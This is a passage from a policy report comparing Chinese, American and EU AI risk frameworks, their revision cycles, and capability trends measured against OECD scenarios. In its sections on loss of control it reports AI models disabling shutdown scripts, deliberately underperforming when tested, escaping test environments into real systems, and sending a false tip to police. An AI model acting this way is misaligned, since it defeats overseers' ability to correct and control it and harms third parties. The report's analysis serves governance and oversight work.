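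The second edition also introduced five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An organisation grades each risk by where it uses the system, how intelligent the system is and how many people or processes it affects. A recipe assistant with a few hundred users would be graded low, while an agent that adjusts a province's electricity supply would be near the top, even if both ran on the same model. A taxonomy without grades would list the same risks for both. Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather high-level and bureaucratic, and TC260 expected regulators in each industry to work out the details.

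Neither edition was binding, but Chinese officials turn such documents into technical standards quickly. Four months after releasing the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading. By contrast, NIST's framework has mostly remained advice.

### The third edition

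TC260 released a third edition on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), the committee updated the classification of risks in response to new trends in AI and new safety challenges. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) points more specifically to the past year's progress in planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and using tools, and to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

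The new edition gives AI agents their own group of four risks: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Embodied AI, which includes robots and self-driving vehicles, has four more. One is that a fault in a single machine spreads through a fleet, much as in the Canadian story of a bad update that stopped a million robots. TC260 also added a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

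In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng called the framework's inclusion of agentic and embodied AI a "structural shift", because an agent's online actions now have physical consequences. Wen also said that the framework is voluntary but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

Some of the categories cover risks that are not yet routinely tested for. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre of the Cyberspace Administration. Wang said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. The framework lists measures for all three risks, but a company may have no dependable way to show that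 its measures work.

Annual editions can also supersede a framework before the standards based on it are finished, a problem NIST has avoided. A technical standard can easily take more than a year to write, so the people who volunteered in September 2025 to draft a grading standard may have run into it. TC260 reduced the disruption by keeping the three classes and three grading factors.

### Loss of control in seven documents

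Loss of control is the best risk to follow through these documents because drafters in both countries had to decide how to handle it before there was much evidence. The table covers only final documents.

| Document | How loss of control appears | Measures attached |
|---|---|---|
| US framework 1.0, January 2023 | Absent | A general way to deactivate systems |
| US generative AI profile, July 2024 | Left out, along with other speculative risks | None |
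| Chinese framework 1.0, September 2024 | A remark, last in the list of ethical risks | None of its own |
| US taxonomy of attacks, March 2025 | Absent, since every entry needs an attacker | None |
| Chinese framework 2.0, September 2025 | A category | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers |
| Chinese framework 3.0, September 2026 | A guiding principle, a risk of the model and a possible effect on society | Countermeasures for each class of risk, an appendix on agents |
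| US key practices for incidents, October 2026 | A defined type of incident | Ten practices |

In its 2024 framework, TC260 described the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". Such an AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from humans. TC260 listed two measures for ethical risks, filtering training data to prevent discrimination and having emergency controls in important sectors, but these did little to address loss of control. Elsewhere in the framework, it told users in those sectors to keep AI under human control but didn't explain how.

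The second edition added proper measures to address the risk. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix put human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI, and that TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explanation of the framework, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

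By 2026 TC260 treated much of the risk as an engineering problem rather than an ethical one. It now lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" alongside hallucination among the ordinary safety problems of models. This covers models that break rules to complete a task, obtain permissions nobody gave them, deceive their testers or refuse instructions. The description does not require a model to be self-aware or to seek power. An accompanying box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into a real outside system to get a better score. Judged by the evidence, a long-term risk had become an emerging one in two years, and some of its milder forms were already current.

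*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by the American agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

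This definition handles the Claude incidents of 2026 better than any of the taxonomies did. It covers the model that escaped the limits on its own web tool and, because it includes "implicit" policies, probably also the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, which would have helped the police. But an operator must know that no attacker was involved before it can apply the definition, and the players in RAND's exercises spent a simulated week trying to establish that.

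China's drafters named the risk in 2024 and added measures to address it in September 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. The American agencies excluded it in 2024 and wrote guidance after incidents had occurred. China's example shows that a government can add a category to its guidance before the harm occurs, so the objection that revised taxonomies always trail events is too strong.

This is a small success, though, because listing a risk takes little effort, and a list broad enough to include AI becoming self-aware will anticipate some later problem. The measures also fitted the later incidents poorly. A circuit breaker helps when someone can see that a system is out of control, but one of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months. Detection would have helped more, and the American practices, written with those failures in mind, devote two of their ten items to it. There is no public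 evidence that any developer acted differently because of either document.

### A crosswalk that TC260 did not supply

To see what changed between two editions, readers need a crosswalk, a table showing where each old category went. NIST has published crosswalks between its framework and those of other bodies, including authorities in Singapore and Japan. Crosswalks between versions of the same document are much rarer. None of the three appendices in the third Chinese edition is a crosswalk to an earlier edition.

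The table below, compiled for this report, compares the inherent risks in the first and third editions. TC260 may well have made some of the changes in the second edition.

| First edition, 2024 | Third edition, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability; bias; robustness | The same three, in a new group for algorithms | Moved |
| Unreliable output | Hallucination | Renamed |
| Theft and tampering; adversarial attack | Injection attacks | Merged |
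| Improper content and poisoning in training data | Improper content; poisoning | Split |
| Illegal collection of data; data leaks | Improper data processing | Merged |
| Poor labelling of data | Poor labelling of data | Kept |
| Software defects and back doors; computing; supply chain | Components; computing; supply chain | Kept, with one renamed |
| None | Unreliable safety mechanisms; behaviour that departs from expectations; unclear data sources; false personal information; flawed synthetic data | Added |

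The number of inherent risks rose from 13 to 17 through five additions, one split and two mergers. The additions are debatable, because the first edition's entry on illegal collection already covered part of what "unclear data sources" means, and false personal information could be a kind of hallucination. The mergers left model theft without its own heading. TC260 now mentions stolen model weights under computing infrastructure, so a company looking for that risk has to know to check there.

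Without a crosswalk between editions, even specialists can misremember an earlier one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an informed commentary on the second edition, attributes three classes of risk to the first, including derivative risks, but the first edition has only two. The writer seems to have sorted the first edition's contents into the newer classes. A reader who relied on the commentary would conclude that the classification had hardly changed.

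### How a split can look like a rise

The confusion gets worse when people count incidents by category. Suppose a government agency records 100 AI incidents in a year, 40 under "security" and 60 under "harmful content". Before the next year, it adds a heading for agents and allows staff to file one incident under two headings. The same 100 incidents then happen again. Of the 40 previously filed under security, 15 now belong only under security, 15 only under agents, and 10 under both.

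| Heading | Year 1, old list | Year 2, new list |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 40 | 25 |
| Agents | No such heading | 25 |
| Harmful content | 60 | 60 |
| Sum of the headings | 100 | 110 |
| Separate incidents | 100 | 100 |

Revising the categories could make an agency's figures show agent incidents rising from zero to 25, security incidents falling by more than a third, and total AI incidents rising by 10%, even though the incidents themselves had not changed. Journalists and politicians could then report any of these differences as a real trend.

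The same thing can happen inside an organisation that rates its own risks. If it rates one of five headings as high, 20% of its headings are high. If drafters then split that heading into three, all still rated high, the share rises to three out of seven, or 43%, and the board may think something has gone wrong.

Health statisticians have long faced this problem with causes of death. When they adopt a new classification, they code one set of deaths under both the old list and the new. The agency could do the same with the 100 incidents from the first year. It would find that the new security heading covers 25 of the 40 incidents the old one did, a ratio of 0.625. It could then multiply earlier years' security figures by 0.625 to make them comparable with the new ones.

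This works better for deaths than for AI, because the ratio depends on the share of security incidents that involve agents, which could double within a year. The agency would have to code a new sample under both lists at every revision and treat the adjusted figures for older years as rough. It should also publish the number of separate incidents next to the sum of the counts under each heading, which it could do at no extra expense.

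Headings also overlap in real taxonomies. In the third Chinese edition, a model that breaks out of its test environment and enters a real system appears both as behaviour that departs from expectations and, under cybersecurity, as a self-directed cyberattack. Both placements make sense, because developers need to know about the unexpected behaviour and network defenders need to know about the attack. But a regulator that asked companies to report incidents under each heading and then added up the reports would count the same break-in twice.

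### When the words change or keep changing their meaning

NIST's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" can mislead anyone who compares documents by searching for words. In most writing on AI, including the OECD's scenarios, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, but NIST uses the term much more broadly. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page last modified in September 2026, has an illustration with symbols for health, energy, cars and manufacturing, which the picture's description still calls areas of AI. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI agent" as a system that can receive information and act autonomously towards a goal, whether or not it outperforms people.

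A researcher who counted mentions of superintelligence (SI) in American guidance would find a large increase in 2026 and might mistake it for a new concern with long-term risk. Most of the increase would come from relabeling AI as SI, and a line in a crosswalk noting the change would prevent the error.

The phrase "loss of control" appears in both Chinese editions with different meanings. In one place, the first edition uses it for a car or medical system that malfunctions after misuse or an attack, but its passage on AI seizing power from humans uses the word "uncontrollable". The second edition warns of "loss of control over knowledge" about weapons, meaning that dangerous information gets out. A search for the phrase would find the car malfunctions and leaked weapons knowledge but miss the passage on AI taking power.

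### Deletions and the reasons for them

It is harder to tell why a category was removed than why one was added. Drafters may remove a risk because it has faded, because another heading now covers it, or because a government no longer wants the subject discussed, and the later text looks the same in all three cases.

The American instruction of 2025 is unusual because its reason is public. The White House appealed to free speech and offered no evidence that misinformation had become less harmful. If the final version of the framework omits misinformation, an analyst comparing versions in 2030 should record the omission as a decision about the government's role, not as a sign that the risk declined. People who remember the dispute will know this, but a foreign ministry that uses the American list as a starting point for its own could easily miss it.

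Governments also add categories for political reasons. TC260's list, like its 2024 version, includes the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. This is a real danger for Chinese developers, and the entry is also a complaint about American trade policy. The first edition counted threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI content, and Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding rules on AI. Drafters elsewhere who borrow from either country's list have to separate the entries that reflect what AI does from those that reflect what the government wants.

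Changes between versions would be easier to follow if the reasons for them were stated. NIST has promised a table of changes for its framework, with the version, date and description of each change. It could add a column showing where each old category went and another giving the reason, such as new evidence, a merger, or an instruction from the White House. This would take little extra work because the framework's editors already have this information. An agency under political pressure may prefer not to record White House instructions as a reason, so organisations that use the framework should ask for the reasons column while the draft of version 2.0 is open for comment.

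## Rules that decide when guidance is revised

Some institutions have committed to a schedule for revising their documents. NIST has promised a formal review by 2028, and China's standards committee now publishes a new edition each year. The European Union has gone further by writing review dates into a law, which also specifies who may change each part of it.

### What the European Commission can change by itself

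The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend some of the Act's lists through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. Changing anything else in the Act requires a full legislative amendment.

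The Act lists the high-risk uses in an annex under eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration. The Commission can add or reword a use if it belongs to one of these areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To delete one, it has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission can also change the threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which the Act set at 10²⁵ computing operations during training.

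The European Commission cannot itself add a ninth heading to the list of high-risk uses, or add a new ban. In its first yearly review of the lists of high-risk uses and bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it found that most chatbots used as companions or in place of a therapist would not fit any listed high-risk use. They do not clearly belong under any of the eight headings either, so making them high-risk might well take new legislation. The review clause (European Commission, *Article 112*) gives the Commission until August 2028 to review the headings.

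| What the Commission reviews | When | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | Every year | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Banned practices | Every year | Parliament and Council |
| Area headings, transparency duties, supervision | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and Council |
| The whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council |
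| Enforcement | By August 2031 | Parliament and Council |

The clause sets no separate review date for the computing threshold, although that is the figure technical change is most likely to affect. The yearly reviews continue for as long as the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

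### The first yearly review

The Commission adopted its first review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. It had consulted national governments, collected 547 responses from companies, charities, academics and others in June and July 2025, and examined 3,791 incidents in the OECD's monitor. The incidents dated from January 2024 to 31 May 2025, so the newest were nearly a year old when the Commission adopted the review.

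Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About a tenth involved products like medical devices and self-driving cars, which a different annex covers. The Commission looked closely at about 1,100 incidents, roughly 30% of the total. Two thirds of these raised questions about the bans and one third about the high-risk list.

It proposed no change to the high-risk uses. It found one potential gap in the bans, for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It set aside several other subjects for monitoring, including companion chatbots, debt collection, tenant screening and emotion recognition at borders.

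This caution was reasonable because the duties for high-risk systems had not started, nobody could yet enforce the bans, and most governments thought it was too early to rewrite either list. But the Commission's method also made "no change" a likelier answer, because it assumed that anyone who skipped the question about a list was satisfied with it. Slightly more than 10% of respondents asked for further bans and about 20% for more high-risk uses or areas, but it is unknown how many of the others were satisfied.

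The Commission also excluded incidents that involved a hypothetical risk and had caused no harm. This fits a legal test based on demonstrable risk, but it means a long-term risk cannot be added to the list through the incident analysis. Loss of control, for example, would count only after an AI system had evaded control and hurt someone, or come close to doing so.

The Commission's yearly reviews of the high-risk list will remain short of evidence for some time. High-risk duties will now start in December 2027, after the Act's third anniversary, so the Commission must carry out three reviews before any company has had to comply with those duties.

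### What the 2026 amendments changed

The new date comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025, the provisional agreement to 7 May 2026 and entry into force to 27 July. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Eight months from proposal to entry into force is quick for an EU law, as the AI Act took three years from proposal to publication.

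The regulation closes the gap noted in the yearly review. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the rule only if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

Legislators reached their provisional agreement 13 days before the Commission adopted its report, so the change is hard to credit to the yearly review, although the regulation does refer to the duty to keep the bans under review. Legislators could change the bans through a bill that was already open, mainly to simplify the Act. Without that bill, acting on the same finding would have required a new proposal and a new negotiation.

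The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028, which is why European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. The main reasons for the postponement were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory bodies. The Act requires hiring software to be accurate and robust, for example, but a company needs a standard to know which tests would satisfy an inspector. Parliament and the Council admitted that these delays had made compliance "heavier than expected".

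Postponing the duties has a lasting effect because an AI system already on the market when they begin is exempt from most of them until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have faced the duties from the start under the old date, but under the new one its maker can keep selling it unchanged.

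### Scenarios written by developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, along with a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. Developers who sign have to assess four named risks:

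- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

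Developers must also search for systemic risks beyond these four fixed categories. The Code suggests examples, including concentration of power, damage to public mental health and non-consensual intimate images.

Developers have to write scenarios of how each risk they identify might materialise. These are narrower than the British or OECD scenarios, which describe the world in 2030, because each follows a path from one model to one kind of harm. They also have more direct consequences. Developers use them to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and their testers must work at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario. A new model can qualify for lighter duties as "similarly safe" to an older one only if, among other things, its developer foresees no materially different scenario.

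If a developer's only cyberattack scenario features a criminal working alone, its testers might miss what ten professionals could achieve with the same model. Under the Code, the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and it has a commercial interest in keeping them mild. Outside evaluators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, are the main checks on this.

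The Code also asks developers to divide each named risk into tiers of capability and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which anyone with access can later compare with what happened.

### When developers and the AI Office must revise

Under the Code, each developer describes its methods in a safety framework. The developer must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the text changed. This requirement is stricter than NIST's plan for its own guidance, because the table of changes NIST promised has no column for reasons.

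The triggers are vague because they contain no figures and the developer decides whether its grounds are reasonable. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic's competitors could have treated this as a near miss involving similar models, or decided that their own test environments were different enough that the incident did not apply to them. The Commission can at least question developers about safety incidents, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that it was doing so with OpenAI and Anthropic.

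The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission can also issue guidance between reviews. The chairs had asked for a regular cycle of about that length so that companies could plan, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also wanted a foresight unit because, in their experience, it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the latest developments and work out what they meant for its work. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented its advisory forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so evidently someone is now doing part of that job.

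A revised Code will not automatically bind those who signed the old one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories will be invited to sign the new text and can withdraw at any time. The AI Office therefore has to consider whether a stricter text would lead signatories to leave. It has more leverage than most bodies that issue voluntary guidance, because a developer that leaves the Code must still obey the Act, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

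The computing threshold is a more immediate problem. The chairs wrote the chapter for perhaps five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Supervisors would then spread their attention over many ordinary models. Like CFG's threshold, this one can miss dangerous models that need little computation. The chairs suggested raising the number, giving companies a quick way to contest their classification, or measuring capability instead of computation. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, but the Commission can do so without an amendment.

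### Commitments outside the EU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years, when its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the text. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, dates from December 2023, so the committee could wait until late 2028 to review it. Committees can start a review earlier, and for AI they probably should. A vote to revise then starts a project that ISO normally schedules over 18 to 36 months.

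The slow pace suits a standard like this one, which mostly describes who should be responsible and what they should record. Companies pay auditors to certify that they comply with it, and a new edition every year would make those certificates nearly worthless. A list of attacks on AI agents would need to be revised much more often.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine who must obey the law. The law defines a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer partly by annual revenue above $500 million. Only the legislature can change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold unless Parliament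 or the Council objects. The yearly advice need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so a new kind of danger could go unexamined.

Japan's ministries for industry and communications treat their AI Guidelines for Business as a living document. They released version 1.0 in April 2024 and revised it that November and again in March 2025. The guidelines are voluntary, so the ministries can make a small correction without changing anyone's legal duties. But a company that followed them closely had to check two revisions in less than a year for important changes.

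### A yearly report that fell behind

The International AI Safety Report summarises research for governments, with the support of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The first edition came out in January 2025, but its authors soon concluded that a yearly report was too slow. They published their first "key update" that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained the update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, pointing out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had gone from a recent development to a routine tool.

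The update's figures support this. Between January and August 2025, the length of software and research tasks that the best systems could finish half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. That is a threefold rise in seven months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. The update was itself soon out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the same exam when allowed to use tools.

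The advice to governments also needed changing. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Some models could detect when they were being tested and behave differently, which weakens any guidance that relies on tests. Most of the gains had come without larger training runs, so an official who tracked only training computation, as the EU and California both do in their definitions, would have seen little sign of them.

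A second key update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November 2025, and the second full report came out in February 2026. That made three publications in about four months. The yearly report contained the full assessment, and the short updates covered whatever could not wait for it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI started with a similar arrangement. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, and will deliver the next for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel will also issue briefs on fast-moving subjects, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. These can summarize evidence sooner, but they cannot speed up the arrival of new evidence. The panel warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments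 to act on it.

### How far AI moves between versions

A simple calculation shows how quickly a document falls behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *T* months, and drafters publish a new version every *R* months, then between versions that length grows by a factor of

2^(*R*/*T*)

With a yearly cycle and a doubling time of seven months, the factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. With a doubling time of three months, it is 2⁴, or 16. Three months is not an extreme assumption, since METR's estimates rose from 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to roughly 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every two and a half months, although the later figure is very uncertain.

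Drafting time adds to the lag. If the drafters stop collecting evidence *D* months before publication, that evidence is *R* + *D* months old when the next version replaces theirs, and the factor becomes 2^((*R* + *D*)/*T*).

| Revision cycle | Drafting time | Growth if *T* is 7 months | Growth if *T* is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 12 months | None | 3.3 times | 16 times |
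| 12 months | 4 months | 4.9 times | 40 times |
| 12 months | 12 months | 11 times | 256 times |
| 24 months | 6 months | 20 times | 1,024 times |

The fourth row roughly matches the position of the Commission's first review, if the next one appears a year later. The largest figures can't be taken literally. A 1,024-fold increase from 12 hours would mean tasks that take a person about six working years, far beyond what METR can reliably measure.

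Under the formula, cutting six months from the drafting time reduces the maximum age of the evidence by as much as cutting six months from the revision cycle, without giving organisations extra versions to deal with. It also means that people who read the document on the day it comes out get more recent evidence, which a shorter cycle does not achieve. Drafters under pressure to revise more often should first find out where their drafting time goes. If a finished text spends four months waiting for signatures, they can shorten that wait without disadvantaging anyone.

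The growth factor, like the time horizon, measures capability, not risk. The one gap the Commission found in the AI Act concerned software that makes a fake nude image, which is a very short task. The category "cyber offence" covers both a model that can find ten flaws and one that can find a thousand. Drafters may therefore reasonably decide to leave the categories as they are, even after a large rise in measured capability.

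### The costs of each approach

Because calendar reviews are predictable, researchers can time their studies to inform them, as they did for American air pollution standards, and companies can budget for a possible change. But a review may fall due when there is little to learn. The Commission's first review took up the time of national officials and 547 respondents, largely to establish that it was too early to judge. That work will have been useful if it produces better records for the next review, but holding the review later would probably have yielded more.

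Under a trigger rule, drafters revise the guidance when a specified event has happened. Triggers work best when drafters can state them as a measurement and someone other than the regulated company checks it. The triggers in the EU Code meet neither condition. Computing thresholds meet both, but the amount of computing is only loosely related to danger. Triggers also make it harder for companies to plan, which is presumably why the chairs wanted emergency updates to be so rare.

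Continuous updating keeps a document most current, but it also creates the most work for users, who will at some point stop reading the updates. Suppose a small company needs 15 working days to compare a new version with its existing controls, change its forms and retrain staff. Yearly revisions would take 15 days a year and quarterly ones 60, more than a quarter of one employee's working time. The company must also keep every old version, because an auditor or a court may ask which rules applied on the day it turned down a job applicant.

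Consultation is the part of drafting that officials are most tempted to cut. The Commission gave people six weeks to respond in the summer of 2025. A large developer can have a lawyer respond in two weeks, but a tenants' association may have to wait for its next monthly meeting to decide whether to respond at all. A shorter consultation would therefore change who takes part, and the groups most likely to drop out include those that see the harm first.

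Late standards limit how much more frequent revision can achieve in law. If the Commission had added a high-risk use in May 2026, companies would have had no finished standard for it, just as they had none for the uses already listed. A longer list would have given the standards committees more work and might have delayed the rules further.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can publish whenever there are new findings, because nobody has to comply with a summary of research. Governments could update legal duties less often and still require the responsible agency to respond to each summary within a fixed period, for example 60 days, and explain whether it affects any category in the agency's guidance. Responding would take far less work than a revision. It would also create a public record of warnings that the agency chose not to act on, which is a good reason for the requirement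 and probably why some agencies would resist it.

### Categories that need less revision

Drafters can avoid many revisions by choosing categories that do not depend on current technology. The EU Code defines loss of control without mentioning chatbots, agents or any particular test, so developers can keep using the definition as their systems change. When categories stay the same, organisations do not have to remap their controls, and incidents are easier to compare from one year to the next.

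Broad wording can still miss a harm that nobody considered. The AI Act already banned systems that cause significant harm by deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that this ban did not cover apps that make fake nude images. The ban is about AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, and the person in a fake image has not been manipulated into doing anything. The new ban is much narrower. Companies that could face a large fine are entitled to know which body parts count, what makes an image realistic, and when their safeguards are adequate, and Parliament and the Council needed a very long explanatory passage to settle those questions.

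The widest categories give their users very little information. A new annex in the 2026 amendments lists the kinds of AI that a testing body can be approved to assess. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This code will never need revision to cover new inventions, but a body approved under it might know a great deal about agents and nothing about later technologies. In voluntary guidance, a company could tick off "harmful manipulation" after checking for election propaganda, without checking whether its companion app pressures lonely people to keep paying.

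A sensible compromise is to keep the headings stable and put dated examples under each, which drafters can update every few months. But an example can change what organisations do as much as a new category can. If drafters suddenly add companion apps to the examples under "harmful manipulation", the makers of those apps will have to respond, and they will want to know why they were not consulted.

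## How AI scenarios compare with what happened

Officials who use a set of scenarios to revise guidance need to know whether the set still covers what is happening. They can check whether events have stayed between its slowest and fastest futures, and whether the scenarios differ on the factors that turned out to matter. Scenarios are not predictions, so it is unfair to judge one by whether it came true.

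The first check is limited because the OECD and British scenarios describe 2030. AI developers seldom lose an ability once they have it, so the low end of each set can be proved wrong years early, as soon as real systems surpass it, but the high end can't be proved wrong before 2030. Only the low ends could have been proved wrong so far, so their failure alone does not prove that scenario writers expect too little.

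### The OECD's four paths

The OECD scenarios are the easiest to check because Hobbs and colleagues attached numbers to them. Their projections for software tasks start from GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success. On the lowest path, Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once, to about 4.6 hours, and stays there until 2030. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, added on 19 December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, so it was already above that level before the paper came out in February 2026. The Government Office for Science gives a figure of 12 hours for that February.

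Each range in the table comes from applying the OECD's rules to two dates. The lower figure counts from October 2025, when the OECD stopped collecting evidence, and the higher figure counts from August 2025, when METR measured GPT-5.

| OECD path | February 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026, from a revised GPT-5 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 3.4–4.1 hours | 4.6 hours | 7 hours |
| Slows | 3.4–4.1 hours | 7–8 hours | 11–13 hours |
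| Continues | 3.4–4.1 hours | 8–10 hours | 13–16 hours |
| Accelerates | 3.4–4.1 hours | 9–11 hours | 14–17 hours |
| **Estimate for the best AI** | **12 hours** | **About 40 hours** | **About 40 hours** |

In February the four paths were still identical, because each starts by doubling over seven months. The best AI was about three times as high as the paths. By November it was more than twice as high as the fastest path, even on the most generous reading.

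The November figure is the weaker of the two. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology publication The Information for the finding that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which the table counts as 40 hours. The article also says that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The title of METR's report on its November results, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

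### How far the measurements can be trusted

The last column of the table accounts for a change in METR's test. In January 2026, a month before the OECD paper appeared, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, to about 212 minutes. The OECD started from the old estimate, but the 12-hour figure comes from the new tasks. If the lowest path starts from 212 minutes instead, its ceiling rises to about seven hours.

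That makes the February result less certain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. The whole interval is above the original ceiling of 4.6 hours, but part of it is below the revised one. The revised ceiling is the like-for-like comparison, so an official in February could have said only that the lowest path had probably failed. The November figure removes most of that doubt, although METR had changed its tasks again by then, adding longer and more open-ended ones.

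METR also made a modelling mistake, which it corrected on 3 March. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Cotra quoted the 12-hour figure two days later, so it may already include the correction. If it doesn't, reducing it by the full 20% would still leave 9.6 hours.

Errors in the human completion times matter less when comparing models than when estimating a single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but that would raise GPT-5's horizon as well as those of its successors. The OECD's lowest path allows the horizon to double after GPT-5, and the best model in February had a horizon more than three times GPT-5's on the same tasks.

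There is also reason to think the rise is a real gain in ability, because all the growth since GPT-5 has come above 30 minutes, the range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are harder for AI.

### Which parts of the OECD set still stand

Events have contradicted only the lowest scenario, and only part of it. Hobbs and colleagues set upper limits in that scenario for seven kinds of work, including three minutes for operating a computer by sight and three hours for driving without human help. The METR figures don't cover those two. The scenario also describes AI struggling with physical tasks in messy surroundings and with conversations among several people, which may still be true in 2030.

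The Slows path also looks too low. Under the OECD's rules, it reaches 58 hours in mid-2030. If AI systems were at 40 hours in November 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass 58 hours in about January 2027. About a year later, they would pass 585 hours, the mid-2030 figure for the Continues path. These dates depend on a trend that could change at any time.

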